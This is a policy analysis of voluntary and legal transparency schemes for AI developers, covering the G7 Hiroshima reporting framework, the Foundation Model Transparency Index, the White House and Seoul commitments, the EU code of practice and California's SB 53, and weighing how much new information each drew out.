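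Preferred Networks, which had about 350 employees in 2024, develops PLaMo, a language model designed for Japanese. The company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains written answers to nearly every question.

| Subject of the question | Anthropic's answer | Preferred Networks' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A reference to the hub | It is considering red teaming for its language models |
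| Rewards for outsiders who report problems | A reference to the hub | It has no such programme |
| Publication of test results | Yes, with a reference to its latest system card | Only if a contract requires it |
| Sources of training data | A reference to the hub | Links to a blog post and papers about one model |
| Staff training | Security and privacy training every year; an introduction to the company's safety framework for all new staff | Internal guidelines require training at least once a year |
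| Sharing information about incidents | A reference to the hub, plus a mention of an agreement with other developers | It has had no incidents involving advanced AI |

The pages Anthropic refers to add no information if they were already public and easy to find. Of the three answers without a reference, one is just "yes" to a question about whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks. Another explains how Anthropic tells people they are dealing with an AI system, mostly by listing notices that a customer could already see, such as the terms of service. The third, a three-line answer on staff training, is the most likely to contain something new.

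This count could underestimate the framework's influence. Anthropic helped design the questionnaire, so it had an early idea of what the OECD would ask, and it groups much of the hub under the heading of voluntary commitments. If it wrote some of those pages with the questionnaire in mind, the framework led to disclosures that look like old material in the report because they were already on Anthropic's website. Only Anthropic's staff could say whether they wrote any pages that way.

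Some of what Preferred Networks reported was also already public. It linked to its AI policy, privacy policy and technical papers. Five weeks before the report appeared, Ohno (2025) had presented the company's AI governance arrangements at a public symposium in Tokyo, in a talk titled *Preferred Networksにおける大規模言語モデル開発と活用でのAI安全性の考え方*. The company's answers about committees and responsibilities were therefore probably not entirely new.

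The gaps that Preferred Networks admitted to are better candidates for new information. It disclosed that it was still only considering tests for bias, that its work on identifying AI-generated content had not gone beyond research, and that it did not pay people for reporting flaws. A company has little reason to announce on its website that it has no reward programme, but it has a reason to say so when a form includes a required question about one.

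The disclosure models discussed earlier do not predict such candour, which may have a commercial explanation. Preferred Networks' representative reports in Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi's *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2025) that taking part helped the company win the trust of clients who care about how a supplier manages risk. The handbook also advises companies to write "not yet implemented" instead of leaving a question unanswered, because readers will see the admission as honest. A small supplier may lose little by admitting that it has no red-teaming programme yet, but the same admission would be much more damaging for a company whose models might help someone carry out a cyberattack.

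The Preferred Networks report also shows how a lack of verification leaves apparent inconsistencies unresolved. In one answer the company says it is considering red teaming for its language models, while in others it says it conducts red-team tests on products "as necessary". Both could be true if the tests covered different products, but readers cannot tell, and OECD staff do not examine the substance of reports. Of the participants that did not report again in 2026, Preferred Networks is the one whose second report would have been most interesting, because it could have shown whether the planned tests took place.

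### Why a long answer need not be a new one

Whether a developer gave a link or a written answer may be an unreliable guide to whether the information was new. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives long answers, but much of the detail came from documents that it cites. For example, OpenAI told the OECD that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had examined its GPT-4o model before release, but it had already described this work in the model's system card.

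OpenAI's descriptions of its internal procedures may have added some information. It reported that it assigns each risk it identifies to a particular person and looks for the root cause of significant incidents. These details are useful but too general for an outsider to check. OpenAI also stated that it gives only general information about its training data in order to protect trade secrets, which is the kind of gap that disclosure theory predicts.

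KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, used a generative AI model to draft its answers. Koichi Takagi of KDDI explains in the handbook that the model produced the drafts from public sources within seconds, and that employees then checked them and made the final decisions. KDDI liked this method partly because it avoided any risk of revealing confidential information. Because the drafts came from public sources, they could not have contained any new facts, although employees may have added some afterwards.

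Microsoft's staff likewise built their report on existing documents, including the company's Responsible AI Transparency Report. The handbook recommends this approach to all companies, which can attach public materials instead of writing new ones. The advice is meant to make reporting easy and probably does, but a company that follows it closely will disclose very little new information.

A Japanese company's report can be useful even if it only repeats what the company has already published. Participants must answer in English (the handbook lists checking the translation among the coordinator's tasks), so information previously published only in Japanese can reach many more readers.

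Links have a different weakness, because a company can revise a linked page at any time, as Bogen and colleagues point out. Someone who follows Anthropic's references today may not find what was there in April 2025. A written answer at least records what the company was prepared to state on a given date. Ema and colleagues complained in November 2025 that the OECD's site no longer displayed a participant's earlier report once it had been updated. The OECD's list now keeps the 2025 reports beside those of 2026, which makes them much easier to compare.

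Some of the material that was new in 2025 might have appeared without the framework. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noticed that many participants cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Large developers were preparing for the EU's AI Act in the same months and may have written some of the policies in their reports mainly for that purpose.

### The case for the framework

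The framework's defenders can reasonably point out that the G7 wanted it to help companies learn from one another and readers compare them, as well as to bring out new information. Collecting known facts under common headings is worth doing for the first two purposes.

The benefits most often claimed for the framework are internal to the companies that take part. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed valued the process because it made departments talk to each other. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, reports in the handbook that its staff developed a shared vocabulary for AI governance. SoftBank credits its participation with better training in AI ethics and clearer rules for using generative AI. These statements come from people who worked on the reports, in a handbook meant to encourage others to join, so they deserve some caution. But the same benefit appears in the OECD's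 analysis and the anonymous interviews, and a company plausibly learns something when its lawyers, engineers and managers have to agree on 39 answers.

If so, the framework may have changed what companies do more than what they disclose. A company that finds a gap between its policy and its practice while filling in the form can close the gap before reporting, and the public never learns of it.

A second argument for the framework is that it reaches organisations no other scheme would cover. The Transparency Index concentrates on major developers, and few people would search a Romanian IT firm's website for its policy on AI incidents. Bogen and colleagues found that small developers often gave detailed answers on testing and other technical matters but less on governance. Some also used their reports to advertise. A report from such a firm may be more useful to a business choosing a supplier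 than another summary of OpenAI's policies, but it is much less useful to a government worried about the most capable models.

The common set of questions is probably the framework's most lasting contribution. It lets a reader see within a few minutes that Preferred Networks has no reward programme or that Anthropic answered a question with a link. It helps less when a question's wording lets everyone give the same answer. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Preferred Networks all answered "yes", without elaborating, when asked whether they use incident reports to identify risks.

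### The dispute over ranking

Comparable answers can easily be ranked, which many participants do not want. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed companies and officials a sample ranking of the reports, and some objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple scores could discourage firms from taking part and lead them to write their reports to score well. They recommended that the framework reward companies for trying to be open. The OECD's summary of its own analysis adds that a ranking could penalise honesty.

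The Preferred Networks report lends some support to this view. A scorer who counted safeguards would give the company low marks for its most informative answers, and the next small firm might then describe its plans more vaguely. But a ranking could measure disclosure instead of safety by giving a point for a clear "no" and none for an unclear answer.

Refusing to compare reports also weakens the incentive to report. Bogen and colleagues warn that firms with strong practices gain little from reporting if outsiders cannot tell them apart from firms with weak ones. They add that companies may resist closer comparison because it would expose their shortcomings. The lack of comparison also protects firms that never report. The pressure on such a firm depends on customers, investors or officials noticing that its rivals have disclosed something it has not, which is unlikely while the rivals' reports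 consist largely of links to their own websites.

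## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: what happens when researchers ask and score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index publishes a ranking of developers with every edition, whereas many of the companies that report to the OECD do not want their answers ranked. In 2024 the index also recorded which facts each developer was making public for the first time, and this is the most direct evidence on whether a voluntary request makes AI developers disclose more. Developers disclosed a good deal of new information that year, but much of it came from smaller firms, and only half as many companies wrote reports for the next edition.

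### How the index works

A foundation model is a large AI model that companies can adapt to many uses. For the index's first edition, in October 2023, the team searched public documents about ten developers' leading models and gave the developers an average score of 37 out of 100. Since 2024, the team has asked developers to write their own reports, which can include information the developers had not published before.

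The index scores companies on yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds to misuse. A company earns the same point whether the fact it discloses is embarrassing or flattering.

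Developers had four weeks to write their 2025 reports and could ask for two more. Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The team sent every company its draft scores and gave it a week to start responding. Long email exchanges and video meetings often followed. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, which Wan and colleagues say did not affect the scoring.

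Only some of the index's indicators concern safety. Five cover risks, and five cover mitigations, which are mostly changes to the model that make it less likely to cause harm. A few others, such as those on incident reporting, also relate to safety.

| Company | Wrote its own 2025 report | Total (of 100) | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | Yes | 72 | 2 | 2 |
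| AI21 Labs | Yes | 66 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | No | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | Yes | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | Yes | 39 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | No | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | Yes | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | No | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | No | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | No | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 14 | 0 | 0 |

On average, companies earned 32% of the points for risks and 37% for mitigations. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Eight listed their mitigations, and three of them published evidence on how well the mitigations worked. No company released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat those tests.

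The total score is a poor guide to safety disclosure. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, has more than twice OpenAI's total, but OpenAI earned more points for both risks and mitigations. A reader who cares mainly about dangerous capabilities will learn more from those two scores than from the overall ranking.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, argued in a critique of the 2023 edition that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. It called the result a "pay-to-win game", because a company could hire staff to write something about every item on the list. The critics were not neutral, since they had worked on a model in the index or belonged to institutions that had, and they thought it deserved a much higher score. The 2025 results only partly support their argument. AI21 Labs and Writer scored far higher than Google, Amazon and Meta,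 which are far larger companies. But some points are certainly easy to earn, and all 13 companies got one for publishing their terms of use.

### What developers revealed in 2024

In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues asked 19 developers for reports, and 14 sent them. The researchers found that these developers disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public when the process began. Some of this information was too vague to earn a point, so it raised the average score by 14.2 points rather than 16.6. Without it, the average would have been about 44 instead of 58.

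The largest share of the new information concerned the workers who create training data, though several companies stated only that they used no such workers. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, disclosed that it employed all of its data workers directly, in Germany. The other main subjects were computing power and the rules for users. Six companies disclosed for the first time how much computation their model had required, and four disclosed how much energy.

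Much less of the new information was about what a model might do wrong. Twelve of the 14 developers described risks, but only five earned the point for testing for unintended harm, such as bias, and only four earned the point for testing for deliberate misuse.

Detailed answers are not always reliable either. The developer Writer reported training its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, for a total of 910,000 chip-hours, but running that many chips for that long would take about 1.8 million. The chips may have been idle half the time, or one of the figures may be wrong. Writer still earned its points, because the scorers look for a clear figure and do not audit it.

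Companies also varied widely around the average of 16.6. New information accounted for roughly half the scores of AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. By a rough calculation, these three firms earned about half of the points all 14 developers gained from new information. OpenAI contributed one new item, an explanation that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool was inaccurate.

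Three companies submitted the same model in 2024 that the team had scored in 2023. The indicators were also the same, so these companies' scores are unusually easy to compare across the two years. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta gained six and OpenAI gained one. Some of the 50 points may reflect public information that the team missed in 2023. But AI21 Labs also published its first model card for this model during the 2024 process, probably because it had been asked for information.

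Most of AI21 Labs' new disclosures therefore probably reflect a real increase in disclosure. The evidence for an increase is weaker for the five developers whose new models may explain some of the change.

Developers gave the team several reasons for the remaining gaps. Some feared lawsuits over their training data or wanted to protect trade secrets. Some did not have the information, for instance because a cloud company held the energy figures. Large companies also found it hard to get lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree on a release. Some developers said they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were.

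### Who reported in 2025

For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 developers to write reports, and only seven agreed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, reports this as 30% of the companies asked, down from 74%. All seven had also reported in 2024.

Part of the fall is due to the choice of companies. The team approached at least 11 companies that had reported in 2024, and seven of them reported again. It failed to recruit any new ones, including xAI and the Chinese developers.

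The team scored six of the other companies anyway because they seemed too important to leave out, and dropped the remaining ten. Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

A third company argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses, so the argument is hard to accept as a general rule. A supplier may still prefer to give its customers the information privately.

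Microsoft declined to take part in the index in the same year that it filed a report under the G7 framework, which does not score reports. Cohere declined in both 2024 and 2025, then reported to the OECD in 2026. These choices are consistent with the worry that ranking discourages companies from taking part, but the index also requires far more detail than the OECD does, which could also explain them.

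Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not write reports for the 2025 index. They also did not answer a survey for a 2026 safety ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

### Why companies that reported scored higher

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. The 29-point gap reflects access to information, selection and effort, as well as any effect of taking part.

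Some facts are available only from the company. For example, outsiders could hardly have worked out how IBM organises the staff who build its models. Wan and colleagues found that on 59% of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. IBM accounts for much of that figure, because it earned every point in this part of the index.

To see whether the companies that reported were more open anyway, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that researchers could check without a company's help. These depend on something necessarily public, such as a log of changes to the model. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is equivalent to about 18 points out of 100, so the reporting companies' greater openness could account for much of the 29-point difference. This is a rough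 indication, because six indicators are few and a company that publishes a change log may still be secretive about its training data.

Scores also depend on how much effort companies put in. When companies responded to their draft scores, they clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators and gained an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19. The 9.71 average probably covers only the seven companies that had written reports, since 68 points divided by seven is 9.71. If so, those seven averaged about 44 before this round.

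The 9.71-point gain does not measure new information, because a company can earn a point by identifying a document that the researchers overlooked or by explaining an old answer more clearly. Wan and colleagues did not publish a count of newly disclosed items for 2025 like the one for 2024, so the 2025 edition is much weaker evidence of added disclosure.

Anthropic did not write its own report, but it commented extensively on the one the team had prepared, and it ranked above four of the seven companies that wrote their own.

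### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average score fell from 57.9 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's announcement, gives the 2025 average as 40 and mentions that the criteria changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the set of companies changed too. The four companies new to the index averaged 21.5 points, which pulled the overall average down.

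The size of the fall depends heavily on which companies are compared:

| Companies | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored (14 in 2024, 13 in 2025) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Those seven without IBM and Writer | 54.4 | 42.4 | −12.0 |

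Among companies that wrote reports in both years, the average score on the index hardly changed. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, which largely offset an average fall of 12 points at the other five. Several better-known companies were among those that scored lower.

Even these comparisons use different indicators each year. Many rules became stricter, but a few became more lenient. For instance, a company can now earn a point by explaining that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. The team also gave developers sample answers for the first time, and IBM copied their format in almost all of its report. IBM may therefore have risen partly because it learned what the scorers wanted, although it also had to supply the facts.

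### What companies stopped disclosing

Comparing what a company disclosed on the same subject in both years is better evidence of whether it became more secretive than comparing its scores. The scores can't show this because the criteria changed.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | The size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | Nothing on the size |
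| OpenAI | Its supplier of computing power, Microsoft Azure | No supplier |
| OpenAI | How it detects misuse and when it warns, suspends or bans users | Only that the model can refuse to make images that may break the rules |
| Meta | The kinds of harmful and unqualified advice that its rules for the model covered | Nothing comparable |
| Meta | The number and type of chips used in training | The type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number |

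In most of these cases, the company had released a new model and published less about it than about the old one, without deleting anything. The old figures remain true of the old model but are little help to someone assessing the new one.

The losses also differ in importance. Meta's total chip-hours are arguably more useful than the number of chips, because they indicate how much computing the model needed. OpenAI's shorter account of how it handles misuse matters more for safety, as does Meta's failure to say which requests its model should refuse. Meta published no technical report for this model, and Google published the documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the delay, according to Stanford HAI.

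AI21 Labs first made its carbon figures public through its 2024 report to the index. In 2025 it gave no such figures for its new model and referred instead to its suppliers' environmental programmes. The scheme had brought out new information, but only for one model. Because developers replace their models so often, a scheme has to secure the same disclosure again each time, and a single good year is little evidence of a lasting effect.

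Companies became more willing to admit that they were withholding information. Anthropic stated that the information was proprietary on 27 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publish the information on 33 indicators, and Google did so on 30. Google sometimes gave a specific reason, such as the risk that figures on computing power would help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. A statement like Anthropic's implies that the company has the information. In Dye's model of disclosure, that removes one innocent explanation for silence, that the company has nothing to disclose, and gives readers more reason to wonder what the answer would have been.

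### An example: protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. One of the new indicators in 2025 was whether the company discloses how it prevents theft or unauthorised release of the weights.

When Wang and colleagues scored the signatories of the White House commitments, they found nothing public on this subject from 11 of the 16 companies as of the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies earned the point. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the index, which they report led some companies to disclose new information.

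The eight companies can be identified from the published scores on the other mitigation indicators: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. AI21 Labs and IBM had already let anyone download the weights of the models in question, so protection against theft hardly matters for those two. The result matters more for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Of the eight companies with closed models, six disclosed something and two, Midjourney and xAI, did not.

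It is uncertain how much of this is added disclosure. Wan and colleagues do not say how many of the eight companies disclosed their measures for the first time, and Wang and colleagues scored a different set of companies. The EU also published its code of practice, which covers security, halfway through the 2025 process. Still, the researchers dealt directly with the companies and saw their answers change, so their account deserves more weight than the two totals alone.

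One reasonable objection to asking about security is that describing a company's defences could help a thief. Wan and colleagues reply that a company can satisfy this indicator with little or no loss of security. Google and Anthropic apparently agree, since both earned the point even though they cite security as a reason for withholding other information. But an answer general enough to be safe may be too general to show whether the defences would work.

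This question probably succeeded because it was narrow and easy to answer. Any serious developer of a closed model has some protection for its weights, so leaving the question blank looks bad. Companies have less reason to answer questions about training data, because a full answer could invite lawsuits and most competitors leave those questions blank too. In 2025, companies earned only 15% of the points for describing the basic properties of their data, and they had also disclosed little in the two earlier editions.

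The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results. Wan and colleagues expect companies to disclose more about training data in the next edition, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of it. The team has matched its indicators to the official form for that summary, so a company will earn the same points whether it publishes the information because researchers asked or because the law requires it.

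## Promises made to governments: did signing lead to publishing?

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Six of them published theirs within about a week of the summit. This is the best evidence that a promise to a government has led AI developers to publish, because six companies acting for their own reasons are very unlikely to all publish in the same fortnight. Other promises are harder to assess, either because nobody recorded what the companies had disclosed before they signed or because the promises were not mainly about publishing.

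### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the original commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments ranged from outside testing to the labelling of AI-generated images. Only one was a promise to publish reports, which would cover what new models could do, where they fell short and how they had performed in safety tests. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

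Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met them. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. A company scored zero for a promise it had kept if it had published no evidence of doing so, even though seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The scores therefore measure how openly companies accounted for their promises, and a low score does not prove that a company broke them.

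Companies that signed early tended to score higher, and so did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. These two findings are almost the same, because the first round of signatories, in July 2023, consisted of the forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and Inflection AI. The six members took the top six places. The White House had started with the companies that built the most powerful models, which also had the most to report. Forum membership may also have raised scores directly, because two of the 30 indicators concerned a forum for sharing information.

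These results cannot show that signing led anyone to publish, because the study had no baseline and no companies that had not signed. The average of 52% is consistent with the commitments having doubled disclosure or having had no effect. OpenAI had issued a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed, so its high marks for public reporting may partly reflect an existing habit. The automated part of the study's search also let in older material, because it covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first signatures and a year and a half before Apple's.

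The researchers could have come closer to an answer by scoring a few developers that never signed, such as Mistral, and applying the same 30 indicators to web pages archived in June 2023.

The commitments were also vague about which models they covered. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than any "currently released", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. It is unclear whether "currently" referred to the summer of 2023 or to the day a new model came out. If it referred to the release day, a company could release a very capable model just behind the leading one without having to publish a report. The version that companies signed in September applied instead to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

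### Safety frameworks before and after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to evaluate because signatories committed to producing a specific document by a specific date. Four companies joined the original 16 after the summit, for a total of 20.

| When the company published a framework | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024 | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (17 May 2024) | 3 |
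| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver | 2 |
| Early 2025, around the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) | 7 |
| Not by late 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 8 |

Seventeen signatories had no framework when the summit opened, and nine of them later published one. A first estimate is therefore that the commitments produced nine new documents. That could be slightly too low, because Google published its framework four days before the summit and may have timed it to coincide with it. It could also be too high. Magic, a small American developer of coding models, was one of the four late joiners and had published its policy by July 2024, so it may have signed because it already had a policy.

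The best rival explanation for the later frameworks is that companies were preparing for regulation. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and under the first draft of its code of practice, published that November, developers of the most capable models would produce a safety framework. A large company selling in Europe would have had to write a similar document during 2025 whether or not it had signed the Seoul commitments.

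Regulation is a better explanation for why these companies wrote frameworks than for why they published them in February. The relevant duties under the Act did not begin until August 2025, and companies that follow the code give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whereas those that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish theirs. xAI released a document marked as a draft on the day the Paris summit opened and did not finish it until August, which suggests that it was trying to meet the summit's deadline.

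Developers outside the commitments provide a rough comparison. In late 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of which had signed at Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, were not among them. Companies that never meant to write a framework had good reason not to sign, so some of this difference must come from which companies chose to sign. That cannot easily explain all of it, since eight companies signed and then published nothing.

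How long the effect lasted depends on when the companies would have published without the commitments. From January 2026, a California law required the largest developers to publish frameworks. Perhaps five of the nine later publishers (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI) are big enough to be covered. If those five would otherwise have waited for the law, the Seoul commitments gave the public their frameworks about 11 months early, or roughly four and a half framework-years in total. Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver are less likely to fall under the law, so their frameworks might not exist without Seoul. This calculation probably understates the commitments' effect slightly, because lawmakers found it easier to require a kind of document that a dozen companies had already produced.

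The public also learned less from each framework than its length suggests. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised considerably more by copying one another.

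The researchers looked for statements in which a developer says how much risk it will accept, chooses a measurable sign that a model is approaching that level, and names the safeguard that must be working by then. An outsider could later use such a statement to check whether the sign had appeared and whether the safeguard was there. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and many used unmeasurable words such as "severe". Most also avoided firm commitments on important decisions, for instance by writing that they "may consider" a pause in development.

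These scores measure whether a commitment appears in the text, not whether it is a good one or whether the company keeps it, so a cautious developer with a short framework will score badly. The weaknesses they identify in the frameworks still matter for disclosure, because readers learn little about what a company will do from a framework that leaves the important decisions open. Some companies have since weakened the commitments in their frameworks.

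### System cards that came late or not at all

A company can satisfy a request for a framework with a single document, but it has to produce a new system card for every model. In 2025, three signatories of the Seoul commitments released prominent models without system cards.

| Model | Released | System or model card | The company's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | The March version was experimental |
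| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | The company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google and OpenAI gave their explanations to the technology news site TechCrunch. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, made the statement about Grok 4 but did not release the test results.

Google's explanation is the least convincing, because anyone with a free account could use the "experimental" model within days. The label did not reduce the number of people exposed to whatever the missing card would have described. OpenAI had a better argument, because it already sold more capable models, so GPT-4.1 was less likely to create a new danger, and a narrow reading of the 2023 commitments would exempt it. But OpenAI was judging its own model, and readers needed the sort of results a card contains to check that judgment.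 Private tests may have made Grok 4 safer, but the public learned nothing from them for six weeks.

The commitments may have prevented other gaps, but these cases show that signing left each developer to decide what counted as a release or a frontier model, and when a card was due. Google and OpenAI had both published cards for earlier models, so a good record before signing did not guarantee later disclosure either.

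### Who signed the EU code

The EU's code of practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company can sign some without the others. These were the positions of the main developers in August 2025, when the European Commission published its list of signatories and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and more than a dozen others |
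| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Announced that it would not sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney |

Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI said the parts it had not signed would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were a mistake.

Mistral, listed in the first row, signed at Seoul but still had no published framework in late 2025, well past the deadline. By signing the code, it agreed to give the AI Office a framework for any model that the Act treats as posing a systemic risk. A scheme backed by a legal duty may therefore have obtained a framework from Mistral when a purely voluntary one did not, though that framework would go to the AI Office rather than the public.

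Wan and colleagues observed that signatories of the code also scored somewhat higher than other developers in the 2025 Transparency Index. The code can't have caused most of this gap, because the companies had settled most of what they would disclose about the indexed models before the code was finished. The Commission published the final version in July 2025, when the index team was already collecting its information, and most of the models had come out that spring.

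The seven companies in the index that signed the whole code averaged 49.4 points out of 100, and the five that signed none of it averaged 33.8. IBM and Writer account for nearly all of that difference. Without them, the other five signatories averaged 35.8, only two points more than the companies that did not sign.

The previous year's scores complicate matters further:

| Group (leaving out xAI, which signed in part) | 2024 average | 2025 average |
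|---|---|---|
| The seven that signed the whole code | 51.9 | 49.4 |
| AI21 Labs and Meta | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Midjourney | Not scored | 24.0 |

The 2025 gap reflects selection, since signatories already differed from the other companies before they signed. But the signatories were not simply the companies with a long record of openness. In 2024 they scored well below AI21 Labs and Meta, which did not sign. Most of the 2025 gap comes from three companies that were new to the index and disclosed little.

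A difference-in-differences calculation from the same table would be badly misleading. The signatories' average score fell by 2.4 points between the two editions, while the average for AI21 Labs and Meta fell by 19, which would imply that the code raised disclosure by more than 16 points. This estimate is unreliable because the comparison group contains only two companies, the index had replaced most of its criteria, and the code came almost too late to influence the scores. Some companies may have disclosed more because they had read the drafts, but we can't estimate the size of that effect from these figures.

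### What California made compulsory

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned several of these promises into legal duties. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Stelling and colleagues note that it must cover models the company uses only internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why.

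The law would have treated the three missing cards of 2025 differently. xAI could not have taken six weeks to publish its report, because the law requires one by the time of release. OpenAI could not have relied on its own view of whether a model was a frontier model, because the law defines the term by the amount of computing used in training. Google might still have argued that its model was exempt, since the law excludes models shared mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate them, but that would be a strained description of a product open to the public.

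California can fine a developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The vague wording they found in the frameworks makes violations even harder to identify. For example, a developer that has promised to "consider" a pause keeps that promise by considering one. The threat of a fine therefore gives lawyers a reason to remove any firm promise that the law does not require.

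The law's first year left basic questions open, including which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, still discussed both questions in November. The report is broadly favourable to the law, and some of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI. It describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so how California settles these questions will affect what companies disclose elsewhere.

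The law has probably led few companies to publish a framework for the first time. Of the eight Seoul signatories without one, several are too small to reach the revenue threshold. IBM easily exceeds it but specialises in small models that need far less computing than the law's minimum. Most companies that meet both tests had already published by February 2025. For them, the law's contribution is that they can no longer let a framework lapse without penalty, as Amazon or Meta could have done when frameworks were voluntary.

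The Seoul deadline led companies that had no document to publish a first one, and California's law made the largest of them keep it up to date. Because companies often disclosed something in one year and not in the next, that requirement matters more than a count of new publishers would suggest.

Laws that have nothing to do with AI can also force developers to disclose risks. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors what might go wrong, whether or not it has signed a voluntary commitment. Duball reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and acknowledges that autonomous models could do real harm through errors, misalignment or security flaws. Because a prospectus is written for investors, it will contain more about what a failure could cost the company than about how the model performed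 in tests.

### The Joint Commitment as a public promise

The six companies that signed the White House's Joint Commitment in September 2026 promised to disclose very little to the public. The commitment's effect on disclosure depends on whether anyone could hold them to their promises and, in doing so, find out what they had been doing.

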